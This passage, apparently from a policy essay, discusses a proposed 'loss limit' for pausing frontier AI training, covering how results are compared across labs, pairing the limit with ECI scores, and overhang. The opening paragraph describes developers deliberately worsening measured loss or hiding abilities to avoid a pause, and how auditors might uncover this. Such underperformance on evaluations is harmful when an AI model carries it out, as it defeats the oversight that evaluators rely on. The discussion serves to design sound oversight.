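A loss limit gives developers a reason to score badly, whereas evaluators of public leaderboards usually look for scores inflated by training on the test. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability its developer has hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company might have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could raise the measured loss.

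The problem of comparing labs is easier to solve. OpenAI can't send its private code to its rivals, and Anthropic uses different data. If each lab set a limit on its own scale, it could choose a lenient one and outsiders would struggle to tell. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Ivanov has more or less done so for open models, using recent text and correcting for differences between tokenizers. For closed models, the third party would also need the base model's probabilities, which companies don't normally reveal. Don't Worry About the Vase would at first accept figures that can't be compared between labs, because the trend within each company matters most.

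Before Kaplan's reply, Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations, and Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic hadn't named a concrete metric. Kaplan now presents the trend in ECI scores alongside the trend in loss and argues that a complete system for pacing development would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss. It makes sense to use both measures and pause when a model reaches either limit. ECI would register gains from post-training, and the loss limit would still work after benchmarks had saturated. A developer that deliberately raised its loss to avoid a pause would also have to hold down its benchmark scores, which customers look at. Like any limit on capability, the two together would still miss a model becoming cheaper to run or more widely available.

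### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on the models a lab may train doesn't stop its researchers from finding better ways to train them. Larsen and colleagues use the term *overhang* for improvements that a company has discovered but not used. If OpenAI's researchers kept up the 2026 pace during a one-year limit, they would have methods to lower loss by about another 0.156, more than the difference between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematical results. When the limit ended, or if one company broke it, models could improve very quickly. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere.

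Caps on training compute have a similar drawback, because unused chips accumulate. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that a loss limit creates less than a cap on general capability would, since labs could still use their improvements in post-training. They also argue that an overhang does net harm only if the rush at the end of the slowdown does more harm than the delay did good. There may be no rush if the labs loosen the limit in small steps, which is roughly what Altman and Brockman have in mind.

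The three of them support the proposal, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They considered a simple version, in which no lab trains a model with lower loss for at least the next few months, and judged it helpful if a reasonable third party ran it. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. Restricting research would shrink the overhang, but it would lose one of the main advantages of a loss limit, which is that auditors can check a model's loss by running it on a set of texts. To enforce a limit on research, they would have to know what a company's scientists, and increasingly its AI systems, were working on.
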